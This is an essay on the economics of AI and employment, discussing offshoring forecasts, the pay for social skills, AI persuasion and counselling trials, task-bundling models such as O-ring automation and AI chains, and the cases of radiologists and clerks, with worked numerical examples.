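Blinder hoped to use O\*NET to calculate how easily each occupation could be moved offshore, but he gave up. The database rates how important it is in each occupation to communicate with people outside the organisation, but it doesn't separate phone calls and emails from meetings, so editors and telemarketers score highly. He and an assistant therefore rated the occupations by hand, on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for work that is easier to offshore. Financial analysts got 76. Sales managers got 26, because O\*NET rates building relationships and influencing people as important in their job. Blinder put college teaching in the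 group least likely to be offshored, but wondered whether he believed that online teaching was much worse or only hoped so.

Twelve years later, in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, a report for the freelancing platform Upwork, Ozimek (2019) compared the scores of 414 occupations with their actual job growth and found no relationship. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a press account of the 26 most offshorable occupations: 15 had added jobs and 11 had cut them, for a total loss of fewer than 200,000 over ten years. Upwork makes its money from remote work and had a commercial interest in this result, but the employment figures came from the Census Bureau.

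Ozimek also found that the share of people working at home rose most in the occupations that Blinder had rated as easiest to send abroad. So Blinder was rather good at identifying work that needs no presence. For the first decade, though, American firms mostly let Americans do this work from home instead of sending it abroad.

The second decade looks somewhat different. Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025) used online professional profiles to track US-based companies with more than 50 employees. From 2019 to 2024, these companies' headcount in highly remote-suitable roles grew by 48.7% abroad and 34.2% at home. In other roles, it grew by about 29% in both places. Remote-suitable work therefore shifted toward other countries, as Blinder feared, but the home workforce in those roles still grew, so this is far from mass displacement.

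A quarter of jobs could supposedly be moved abroad, and most of them stayed. This is only limited evidence that human work will last, because the obstacles were largely specific to hiring people abroad. Ozimek attributed US clients' continued preference for US freelancers partly to a shared language and culture. Current AI systems write fluent American English and cost far less than a programmer anywhere, so those obstacles probably protect jobs much less against AI than they did against offshoring. Clients who care who they are dealing with would be an obstacle to both.

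### The pay for social skills

*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that employers value social interaction. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of US jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points. The share requiring a lot of maths but little interaction, including many jobs in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Jobs that combine social and technical skills did best, and their wages grew by 26% over the period, according to a news report on the study (Powell, 2017).

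Occupations could have grown for other reasons, so Deming also compared workers aged 25 to 33 who had entered the labour market in the mid-1980s with those who had entered in the mid-2000s. Social skills predicted wages and full-time work considerably better in the later group. He suggested that computers had taken over other work but not social interaction, because reading people depends on knowledge that nobody can write down as rules. The Harvard Gazette (2017) reported that computers fell far short at dealing with people.

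That was fair in 2017, and Deming had added "at least so far". But his data end in 2012, when no computer could hold a conversation, so they can't show what happens to pay once machines are good at it. His model also treats social skill mainly as something that makes it easier to divide work among colleagues. If one person with AI can do what a team used to do, there are fewer colleagues, and social skill could lose value for that reason alone.

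Deming has since changed his argument. In a 2026 episode of his podcast, he accepts that AI is already better than people at recognising emotions in faces, and says the human advantage lies in relationships, where one person builds a detailed picture of another over time. He cites a 2025 study in which language models asked for clarification a third as often as people do, and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often. This is a good observation about current chatbots, but developers can presumably train the habit away. His claim about relationships is stronger, because a relationship depends on shared history as well as skill.

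### When AI does the talking

Researchers have tested persuasion harder than any other part of interpersonal work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from 132 crowd workers chosen to represent the UK public to elite debaters who had received coaching and feedback on their persuasiveness. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

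The AI was instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that earlier research had found to work best. This suggests that some apparent skill at persuasion is really the ability to produce relevant facts quickly, which falls under exchanging information. The trial's conditions were also easy for a machine, because the conversations were in text and between strangers, and people lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

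AI can also influence what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people each chose a book. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored one. In the AI-chat condition with the largest effect, 61.1% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% in the condition with the smallest. The experiment shows that AI can sell, but not that it sells better than people, because no human salesperson took part.

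*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a paper on an AI system trained to sell, summarises a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals. Chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones when customers were not told they were dealing with a chatbot. When the company told customers this at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

The pitch was just as competent after the disclosure, so customers must have been reacting to the fact that a machine was making it. This is the best evidence that trust depends partly on the other party being human. But it is seven years old, and customers who now talk to chatbots every day may mind much less. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant raised a large online retailer's sales by 16.3% compared with offering no service, with no increase in returns or drop in ratings. How long people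 keep sales jobs therefore depends on what AI can do, on customers' habits, and on whether sellers have to disclose that they use AI.

Leaving aside who is legally responsible for the decision, a preference for human contact protects a task from automation only when the person who has that preference can refuse the alternative or is paying. A customer who dislikes dealing with a machine can hang up, and the company loses a sale. An employee being dismissed may resent hearing the news from a chatbot far more than a borrower would resent dealing with one, but she can't hang up or go elsewhere, so her employer may decide to accept her resentment.

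*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) reports a counselling trial in which 60 Afghan women were randomly assigned to three groups. One group talked to GPT-4 with instructions to listen with empathy and without judgement, one talked to GPT-4 without those instructions, and one stayed on a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly in the first group compared with the other two. The trial was small and did not include a human counsellor for comparison, and Sahab and colleagues recommend such tools as a complement to therapy.

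*A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (2026) covers more studies and finds that some AI agents rival human clinicians at reducing symptoms, though people have to monitor them in case a user is in crisis. It also finds that users still prefer a human response to AI empathy. Wording doesn't seem to explain this preference, because a 2025 paper by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, cited in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), found that outside raters see AI as more compassionate than expert humans. Unlike those raters, who judge the words, people in distress may also care whether anybody is there.

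Care and company are therefore the part of interpersonal work most likely to stay with people, at least when patients want them for their own sake and not as a means to better health. Software may work well for someone who wants relief from depression. But a dying man who wants company may want a person who chose to spend the afternoon with him, and a chatbot cannot be that person, however well it converses. There is less evidence for this than there is on persuasion, and some patients will be content with a chatbot that is always available.

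Apart from some video counselling, little of the work that depends on human presence happens on a screen, so this dependence protects few of the jobs that people usually mean by knowledge work from automation. It does complicate the expert panel's definition of AGI, which would class sitting with a patient, like a lawyer's negotiating, as a non-physical task. Any comparison between AI and a professional would have to count whether the patient thinks anyone came, and a more capable model might not change the patient's view.

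## If AI can do most of a job's tasks, can it do most of the job?

A hospice nurse sits with dying patients, but also orders drugs, writes notes and plans visits. AI could take over much of this job without replacing the part that depends most on a person. In May 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. He meant this hopefully, because the remaining work could expand to fill the day and each worker would get far more done. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that lawyers might instead have less legal work, and firms might employ fewer of them.

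### What averaging assumes

Many people misread an average exposure of 90% as meaning that 90% of the job will disappear. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how a recent ranking of occupations by exposure, published by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, spread online as a forecast of job losses. Karpathy had made it in a weekend by having a language model judge how digital each job was, and his website warned against reading it as a forecast.

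Even a careful reader of an average across tasks has to assume that the tasks are separable, meaning that automating one doesn't affect the others. This is reasonable for a translator working through a pile of unrelated letters, because a machine that translates half of them doesn't change the other half. The assumption fits bridge design poorly, because good drawings don't make up for a wrong load calculation, and an engineer who no longer has to do the drawings may calculate the loads more carefully.

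Averaging also leaves out the extra work created by splitting a job up. An analyst who hands data cleaning to AI still has to explain what she wants and check the results, and a colleague who takes over half of her project has to learn what she already knows. Economists published several models in 2026 that account for these effects. The models are theoretical, with some early evidence, and lead to different conclusions about how secure a mostly automated job is.

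### Ten tasks, nine of them automated

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which one weak part spoils the whole. They build on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply instead of adding up. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb apply the theory to a worker who has a fixed amount of time and spreads it over the tasks machines haven't taken.

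Imas sets out the model step by step. A job has n tasks and the worker has h hours. The quality of a task is the time the worker spends on it multiplied by a, the worker's productivity. Dividing the time equally gives:

output before = (a × h / n)ⁿ

A machine does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take k of the tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the n − k that are left:

output after = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

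Suppose a job has ten tasks and a ten-hour day. The quality of each task the worker does equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. Before automation, the worker spends one hour on each task, so each has a quality of 1 and output is 1. If machines take over nine tasks and do them exactly as well as the worker did, the worker can spend all ten hours on the last task. Its quality rises to 10, and output rises to 1⁹ × 10 = 10. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. The last task is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole job however well the machines do the rest.

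An exposure index that scored those nine tasks as fully exposed would put this job at 90%. If buyers want no more of the product than before, the pessimistic reading of that number is correct, because one worker now supplies what ten used to and the other nine are surplus. The model differs from the average in what happens if buyers do want more, and in what happens on the way to nine:

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if machines match the worker's old quality | Output if machines are 20% worse |
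|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10 | none | 1 | 0.1 |

Average exposure rises steadily down the table, but output peaks when six tasks are automated. The worker then has 2.5 hours for each of the other four and does them at a quality of 2.5, so automating another with a machine that only matches the old quality of 1 would lower output. Small defects in the machines also compound across tasks. If nine tasks are automated, machines that are 20% worse than the worker was raise output only modestly, and machines below about 77% of the worker's old quality reduce it below its level without automation.

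The size of these gains depends on the generous assumption that ten times the attention gives ten times the quality. If quality grew only with the square root of time, output with nine tasks automated would be 3.2 instead of 10. For some tasks, such as driving to a site, extra time adds nothing. The gains also depend on workers putting their freed hours into the remaining tasks, which a manager usually has to arrange in a real firm.

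Whether this is good for workers depends on demand. Imas imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until automation lets each make ten. If customers want the same number of calculators, the firm needs one worker. If the price instead falls to a tenth, the number of workers needed depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, the firm needs about three workers. At 1 it needs all ten, and at 1.5 it needs about 32.

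Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices built on averages will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. This seems right for jobs that keep at least one essential human task and whose customers buy more as the price falls. Imas warns about jobs with only a few tasks. A firm that spends $10 million automating one of a job's twenty tasks still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, but the same money spent on a job's only remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one physical task, than about management consultants, who score much higher on AI exposure.

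### Unbroken chains of AI work

Gans and Goldfarb don't consider the order of tasks, but *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result, which the paper counts as augmentation. A step counts as automated only if nobody checks its output, and in the model this can happen only when AI also does the next step. A run of consecutive AI steps with one human check at the end is an AI chain.

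Their example is a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. She might define the question herself, then ask AI to find the data, build the analysis and draft the report in a single request. She checks the report and presents it. AI has automated two steps and augmented one, so her five steps have become three tasks.

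If AI fails, she asks again, so the time she expects to spend on a chain is:

time = time to prompt and check the last step / (product of the AI's chances of success on every step)

Lengthening a chain makes success less likely but adds no further checks. This is why a step that people do better can still go to AI. Demirer and colleagues illustrate it with three consecutive steps, here called A, B and C:

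| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each task is assigned separately, a person should do A and B, and AI should do C. A costs 25 by hand and 25 / 0.95 ≈ 26.3 with AI, while B costs 6 by hand and 3.5 / 0.3 ≈ 11.7 with AI. C is cheaper with AI, at 4 / 0.9 ≈ 4.4, so the total is 35.4. If AI does all three tasks and a person checks only C, the cost is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6, less than half as much. AI is bad at B, but if a person did B, AI could no longer do all three tasks in a row, and someone would have to spend 25 on A. It is cheaper to let AI fail at B and try again, which takes about four attempts in all.

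The calculation depends heavily on the final check. It assumes that a person can tell from C alone that something went wrong in A or B, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that some extra checking time per step wouldn't change the result, provided it is less than the time the step would take on its own. Missed errors are a more serious problem. A report based on the wrong sales data can look like a good one, and a data scientist who can't see the difference would have to check the data separately, which breaks the chain. Repeated attempts may also fail in the same way, whereas the model assumes they are independent.

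The order of the steps matters as well as their number. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows with the same four steps. AI does two of the steps fairly well (8 units of effort by hand, 6 to check AI's output, 70% success) and two badly (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If the good and bad steps alternate, doing every step by hand takes the least effort, 28 units in total. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both before a person checks the result, which takes 6 / 0.7² ≈ 12.2 units on average instead of 16 and lowers the total to about 24.2. Both workflows get the same score on an exposure index.

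Small improvements in AI can then cause large increases in AI use. If the alternating workflow starts with a good step, raising the success rate on the bad steps from 30% to 36% makes it worthwhile to chain each good step to the bad one after it. AI goes from doing none of the four steps to doing all of them, although the total cost barely changes. Until then, someone measuring only AI use would have seen no progress.

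Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on O\*NET's tasks, using the exposure labels that human raters assigned in Eloundou and colleagues' study and Anthropic's data on which tasks people do with Claude. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They repeated two of the tests on 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in order.

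The tasks that people did with AI tended to come in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long in the O\*NET data and 1.16 steps long in the business processes, both longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. Long runs were still rare, since both averages are close to 1.

A task was also more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was. The difference was 11 percentage points for each neighbour in the simplest comparison, and 4 to 6 points in comparisons within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity. These differences are sizeable, since about 13% of all O\*NET tasks were done with AI. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference after controlling for these groupings.

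The last prediction was that AI does less of the work where the steps it is good at are scattered. This held in the business-process data, but the O\*NET estimates were close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the ordering, since practitioners recorded the order of the business-process steps, while a language model guessed the order of the O\*NET tasks. That is plausible, but the business-process data have a weakness too. Their AI labels came from matching each step to the most similar O\*NET task, which left only 4% of steps marked as done with AI.

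None of this shows that chaining caused the pattern, because similar tasks tend to follow one another, and people may use AI for several writing tasks in a row because it is good at writing. Comparing tasks of the same kind across occupations removes part of that problem. The evidence fits the model, but the usage data come from an early period when most people used a chatbot for one thing at a time. AI agents that carry out a day's work from one instruction are much closer to the chains the model describes.

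### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can help a worker with one of them, or do that task alone while a person does the other. Which happens depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks. If it costs little, the bundle is weak. AI takes over its task, the job narrows, and workers lose out if demand for the product doesn't grow enough to make up for it. If it costs a lot, the bundle is strong. AI makes the worker better at the job, but the worker still does both tasks and keeps more of the revenue.

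In *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano names three things that make a bundle of tasks strong, or hard to split. One is unpredictable demand, because a firm can't send routine requests to AI and delicate ones to people if it doesn't know in advance which is which. His example is customer service. His co-author Wu spent time with a firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to notice what customers weren't saying and to avoid exchanges that would end up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that constantly switching between AI and human modes would require too much coordination.

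A bundle is also stronger when one task makes a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. Finally, when several people or machines contribute to one result, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake, so clients and regulators have a reason to want one person accountable for all of it.

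Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could search for and book flights without them. US employment in the occupation is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved towards planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano also contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation in 2013, yet the US still has 1.6 million of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their employment will grow 5% by 2034 and that employment of the clerks will fall 6%.

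These cases are persuasive as explanations, but it is easy to call a bundle weak after its tasks have been split up. Forecasting with the theory would require measuring a bundle's strength beforehand. Garicano conceded in a July 2026 talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

The theory is also about AI that does only part of a job. The Hangzhou firm keeps human agents because its AI can handle routine calls but not delicate ones, so splitting the work means handing customers back and forth. An AI that handled both would need no handovers, and the coordination problem that protected the agents would disappear. In a strong bundle, AI must therefore do nearly all of the tasks, not just most of them, to replace the worker. Reaching that point may take years or one more generation of models.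 Garicano would answer that many jobs also depend on authority, because somebody has to settle conflicts between departments and bear the consequences, and that no institutions yet exist for giving AI that role.

Coordination costs can fall in other ways too. In the same talk, Garicano said the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation itself. If it becomes easy for people and AI to hand work to each other, AI takes more of the tasks and leaves "shells" of jobs, which many more people can do and which pay less.

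### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. Radiologists read scans on a screen, the output is clear, and AI can train on plenty of labelled examples. Radiology should therefore be the medical job most likely to consist mostly of one task that AI can do.

Ten years later, radiology is among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, as Garicano noted in his talk. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts radiologists' average US pay at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Imas counts more than 870 AI tools for radiology approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Hinton's warning was wrong, at least about the timing.

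Works in Progress gives three reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists. Models that beat radiologists on standard tests do worse in hospitals, partly because they mainly recognise abnormalities that were common in their training data. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or pay for AI that reads scans alone. Radiologists also spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis.

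Only the last of these has to do with bundling, and on its own it would not keep employment up. Suppose, for illustration, that diagnosis takes 40% of a radiologist's time. If AI did all of it, 60 radiologists could do the work of 100. Employment would then hold up only if hospitals ordered many more scans or radiologists spent the freed time on better care. Demand must therefore explain much of the record hiring, whatever the reason AI hasn't taken over diagnosis.

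Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Willison (2025) quotes, knew of no task at which human radiologists beat AI. This suggests to him that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. He suspects that most people couldn't split their own job into tasks such that automating every one would automate the job. This seems easier to do for other people's jobs because outsiders don't see the parts that hold those jobs together.

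This is a good argument against forecasts that add up task scores, but it shows less about what AI can do. Even if AI outperformed a radiologist on every task, a hospital might still need the radiologist because each of its AI tools does one thing, and somebody has to decide which one to use and what the results mean for the patient. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes a trial in which radiologists used an AI tool called CheXpert. They often misjudged when to trust it, overriding it when its confidence was high and deferring to it when its confidence was low. The article traces the deeper problem to the tool's design, since it was meant to read scans as a radiologist does but couldn't use the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on.

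That is the spillover between tasks that Garicano describes, and it explains why a tool that only reads images could not replace the radiologist. A general AI model can also read a patient's history, so the next decade may be different from the last. Radiology shows that a job can survive for at least ten years after AI succeeds at its most visible task, but we don't yet know whether it would survive AI that could do the other tasks too.

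### When the expert tasks go

Two jobs can lose the same share of tasks and end up in opposite positions. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over many routine tasks in both occupations, such as reconciling bank statements and calculating prices. What was left for accounting clerks was mostly solving problems that need training, whereas inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Autor and Thompson estimate what happened to jobs and to average hourly pay after inflation:

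| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They explain this with a model in which everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the hard ones, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. Economists who count only how many tasks are automated would expect similar effects on both groups of clerks.

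To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared the government's task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each of 303 occupations had gained or lost. They rated a task's expertise by how rare and specialised its words are in ordinary English. Relative pay fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks, while the opposite happened in those that lost inexpert tasks. They admit that demand may also explain part of the result, since the economy may have needed fewer accounting clerks once each could do more.

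The same pattern appears in jobs that software changed more recently. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor said the number of taxi drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, because technology had made the job easier to enter. The number of proofreaders fell and their pay rose once software did the spell-checking.

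AI's effect on a job depends largely on whether the job's cognitive tasks are the ones that require expertise. Autor and Thompson treat simple physical tasks and greeting customers as things nearly every adult can do. If AI takes over the diagnosing and planning in a job and leaves the carrying and greeting, the job may survive in large numbers at lower pay. A forecast that nursing or surveying will survive AI would then be correct about employment but would miss the drop in pay and the loss of expert work. Where the physical work is itself skilled, as in surgery, the opposite could happen, with fewer jobs at higher pay.

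Autor and Thompson assume in their model that the remaining tasks stay together in one occupation. They don't try to explain why tasks belong together, though they point to the effort of communicating. Their example is a professional's travel receipts, which are hard to delegate fully because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

### How firms redraw jobs

Employers can also change which tasks go together. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so giving easy tasks to an expensive worker is wasteful. But when a task passes to somebody else, the new person has to reconstruct what came before. Firms draw the boundary between jobs where these two costs balance.

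AI can make a job narrower or broader, depending on how people use it. If a machine takes standard inputs and gives standard outputs, anyone can run it, and the old job splits into the tasks before and after it. If operating the machine requires knowing the case, the person who knows the case tends to take on more of the work. AI can also change how jobs are divided without automating anything, by making it easier to take over from a colleague, for instance by summarising a long file.

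In The Last Ten Per Cent, Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital lets AI read the images. The hospital might combine consulting with other doctors and overseeing the AI in one broad clinical job, or it might give the consultations to a senior clinician and hire a specialist to monitor the AI. Studies that hold occupations fixed would miss either change.

A strong bundle of tasks can also protect one worker at another's expense. Gans finds that it can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a law firm partner's job is well protected if she keeps the client, the strategy and the final draft. The junior who reviewed documents for her may have had no such protection, and she now does that review herself with AI.

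Demirer and colleagues also studied job design, and in their model AI can make jobs either broader or narrower. AI reduces the skill needed for the tasks it takes over, which makes it easier for one person to hold several of them. But it also makes handovers easier, which favours narrower jobs. Data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

The best data so far come from freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a November report by OpenAI and the freelancing platform Upwork, compares job posts that ask for AI skills, AI tools or corrections to AI output with all other posts. The AI-related posts contained only slightly more tasks, 3.35 on average against 3.19, but they combined tasks in less familiar ways. Pairs of tasks that had appeared together in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related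 posts and 2.4% in the others.

Part of the explanation is that clients now ask for things that didn't exist before, such as integrating a chatbot, since the largest group of uncommon pairs joined an AI task to a traditional one. But in 98.6% of the uncommon pairs, each task had already been common enough on its own, so most of the novelty is in the combination. One post, for example, asks for AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics.

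AI-related projects also had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. Advertised hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients were apparently buying bigger projects at about the same price per hour. On the same platform, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, presumably because many clients now write the drafts themselves with a chatbot. Writing a blog post is easy to separate from a business's other work, so under the theory of weak bundles it should be among the first tasks automated.

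Chin and colleagues present these results as descriptive, and the results have obvious limits. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the idea that AI creates larger freelance projects. Clients who ask for AI work may also be more ambitious for reasons unrelated to AI. And a freelance project is much easier to reshape than a permanent job, since no one has to renegotiate a contract or retrain a department. Ordinary jobs show hints of something similar. In the job adverts studied in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, technical tasks increasingly appeared alongside coordination, documentation and compliance, but the paper notes that such phrases are among the most formulaic in job advertising and don't prove that firms have redesigned anything.

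### A long delay and a sudden finish

The American telephone company AT&T took most of a century to automate one task, connecting calls. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T began replacing its operators with them only around 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross attribute much of the delay to the other parts of the company that had been organized around the operators. Customers needed telephones with dials, for example, and until the new equipment improved, it paid for itself only in large markets. Within any one city, however, the change was quick, and most of the operators' jobs disappeared when the exchange switched to dialling.

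In the ten-task job, automation is again delayed and then happens quickly. Suppose that machines match the worker's original quality and that the firm chooses the lowest cost per unit of output. When machines are very expensive, it automates nothing. As they get cheaper, it goes straight to automating six tasks, because the worker's attention adds most to output when it is spread over the other four. It stays at six while the price of machines falls much further, since replacing the worker on just one more task would lower output. It becomes cheaper to automate all four remaining tasks at once when a machine costs less than about 1/385 of the worker's wage per task. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the firm still jumps from six to ten, but much sooner, at about 1/56 of the wage.

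These numbers are for an artificial job, and they depend on the assumption that many units of ordinary quality can replace one of very high quality, which is truer of routine reports than of surgery. But the reason for the jump applies more widely. Automating one task that a worker now does very well saves the firm nothing, because it still pays the wage, while automating all of the worker's tasks saves the whole wage. A commenter on Imas's essay made the same point about white-collar workers, who could become steadily more valuable until AI can do their last tasks, and then lose their jobs almost at once. Jobs with separable tasks would shrink gradually, so workers would have more warning.

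The jump could be gradual, because firms differ in their wages, software and customers and would not all switch at once, just as AT&T's exchanges did not. People may also keep some bottleneck tasks however cheap machines become, because a patient wants company, for example, or a law requires a signature. But when pay rises and hiring holds steady because people and machines share a job, we can infer little from either about how long the sharing will last. Radiologists' salaries would be about the same today whether AI were two years or twenty years from doing the whole job.

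## Does tacit knowledge set a limit?

How long people and AI will share a job depends on why AI can't yet do the remaining tasks. The oldest explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but can't fully put into words. If tacit knowledge sets a fixed limit on automation, a forecaster could identify the work beyond that limit and exclude it from any forecast of when automation will happen.

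Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how. Cyclists stay upright without knowing the physics of balance, and a beginner who learns the formula still falls off. Applied to automation, the argument is short:

1. People can do many things that they cannot spell out.
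2. Machines can do only what somebody has spelled out for them.
3. So some work stays with people.

David Autor used this argument in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs computers had spared. Computers took over the routine tasks of the 2003 scheme, which were mostly in middle-paid jobs, and employment in those jobs shrank. Nonroutine tasks were in well-paid jobs, such as managing or designing, and in low-paid ones, such as cleaning hotel rooms, so employment grew at both ends of the pay scale. The explanation fits the 1980s and 1990s better than the years after 1999, when most of the growth was in low-paid jobs. Autor attributed much of that change to the dot-com crash and competition from China.

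Autor did not treat the limit as permanent. Engineers could get around it by simplifying a machine's surroundings, as Amazon did in warehouses where robots carry shelves to people, who still pick out the goods. They could also have a machine learn the rules from examples. In 2014 Autor found the results of machine learning uneven, which was a fair assessment at the time.

### Machines that learn from examples

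The second premise is no longer true, because current AI learns from examples, as Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in a February speech (2026). Recognising faces, Polanyi's own example, was one of the early tasks AI learned this way. Phones recognise their owners' faces, although no programmer wrote down what makes a face familiar.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond showed the same thing in an office job. Their study, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. Some agents got an AI assistant that read each chat as it happened and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on past chats, with those from the best agents labelled, so that it would favour what those agents did.

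Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about 30% for novices and weaker agents, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their chats fell slightly. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The weaker agents' wording also moved closer to that of the stronger ones, even though nobody had asked the best agents to explain what they did and they probably couldn't have explained it.

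Support chats are a favourable case, because nearly everything a good agent does appears in the text. Agents also read each suggestion and could ignore it, so the study shows that AI can pass on know-how but doesn't show that it can work without the agents. Much of what experienced people do is recorded less fully. An account manager may help a client most by deciding not to send an email, and the company's records would not show that decision.

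AI can also acquire know-how without human examples if its results can be scored. Mathematicians often describe choosing how to approach a problem as a matter of intuition. But computers can check a finished proof, so developers can train a system on its own successes and failures even if mathematicians can't explain their intuition. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham's lecture *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (2026) opens with mathematicians' dread and excitement after AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

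One premise that fits current AI is that machines can learn any task that leaves a record or produces a result someone can score. Some work would still be out of reach, but the limit now depends much more on what firms record and measure, which they can change, than on what people can put into words.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found in the 1970s that no laboratory could build a working copy of a new type of laser from published descriptions alone. Scientists succeeded only if they had been in contact with someone who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguished three reasons why knowledge stays tacit, each with a different remedy.

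**Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't. A new analyst who takes over a monthly sales report may not hear that the finance director never reads past the first page, or that "revenue" leaves out a subsidiary the company sold in spring. An AI system given the same assignment would make the same mistakes. Access to old emails, past reports and meeting transcripts would fix most of them, since the answers are usually there. The 2026 exposure index by Mouchel and colleagues assumes an AI without special access to company systems, so its scores leave out whatever such access would add.

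An AI's context won't include what people deliberately keep quiet. A manager may tell a trusted colleague over lunch why someone didn't get a promotion, but would never type the reason into a system that keeps logs. An AI colleague would therefore probably miss a good deal of office politics, however capable it was.

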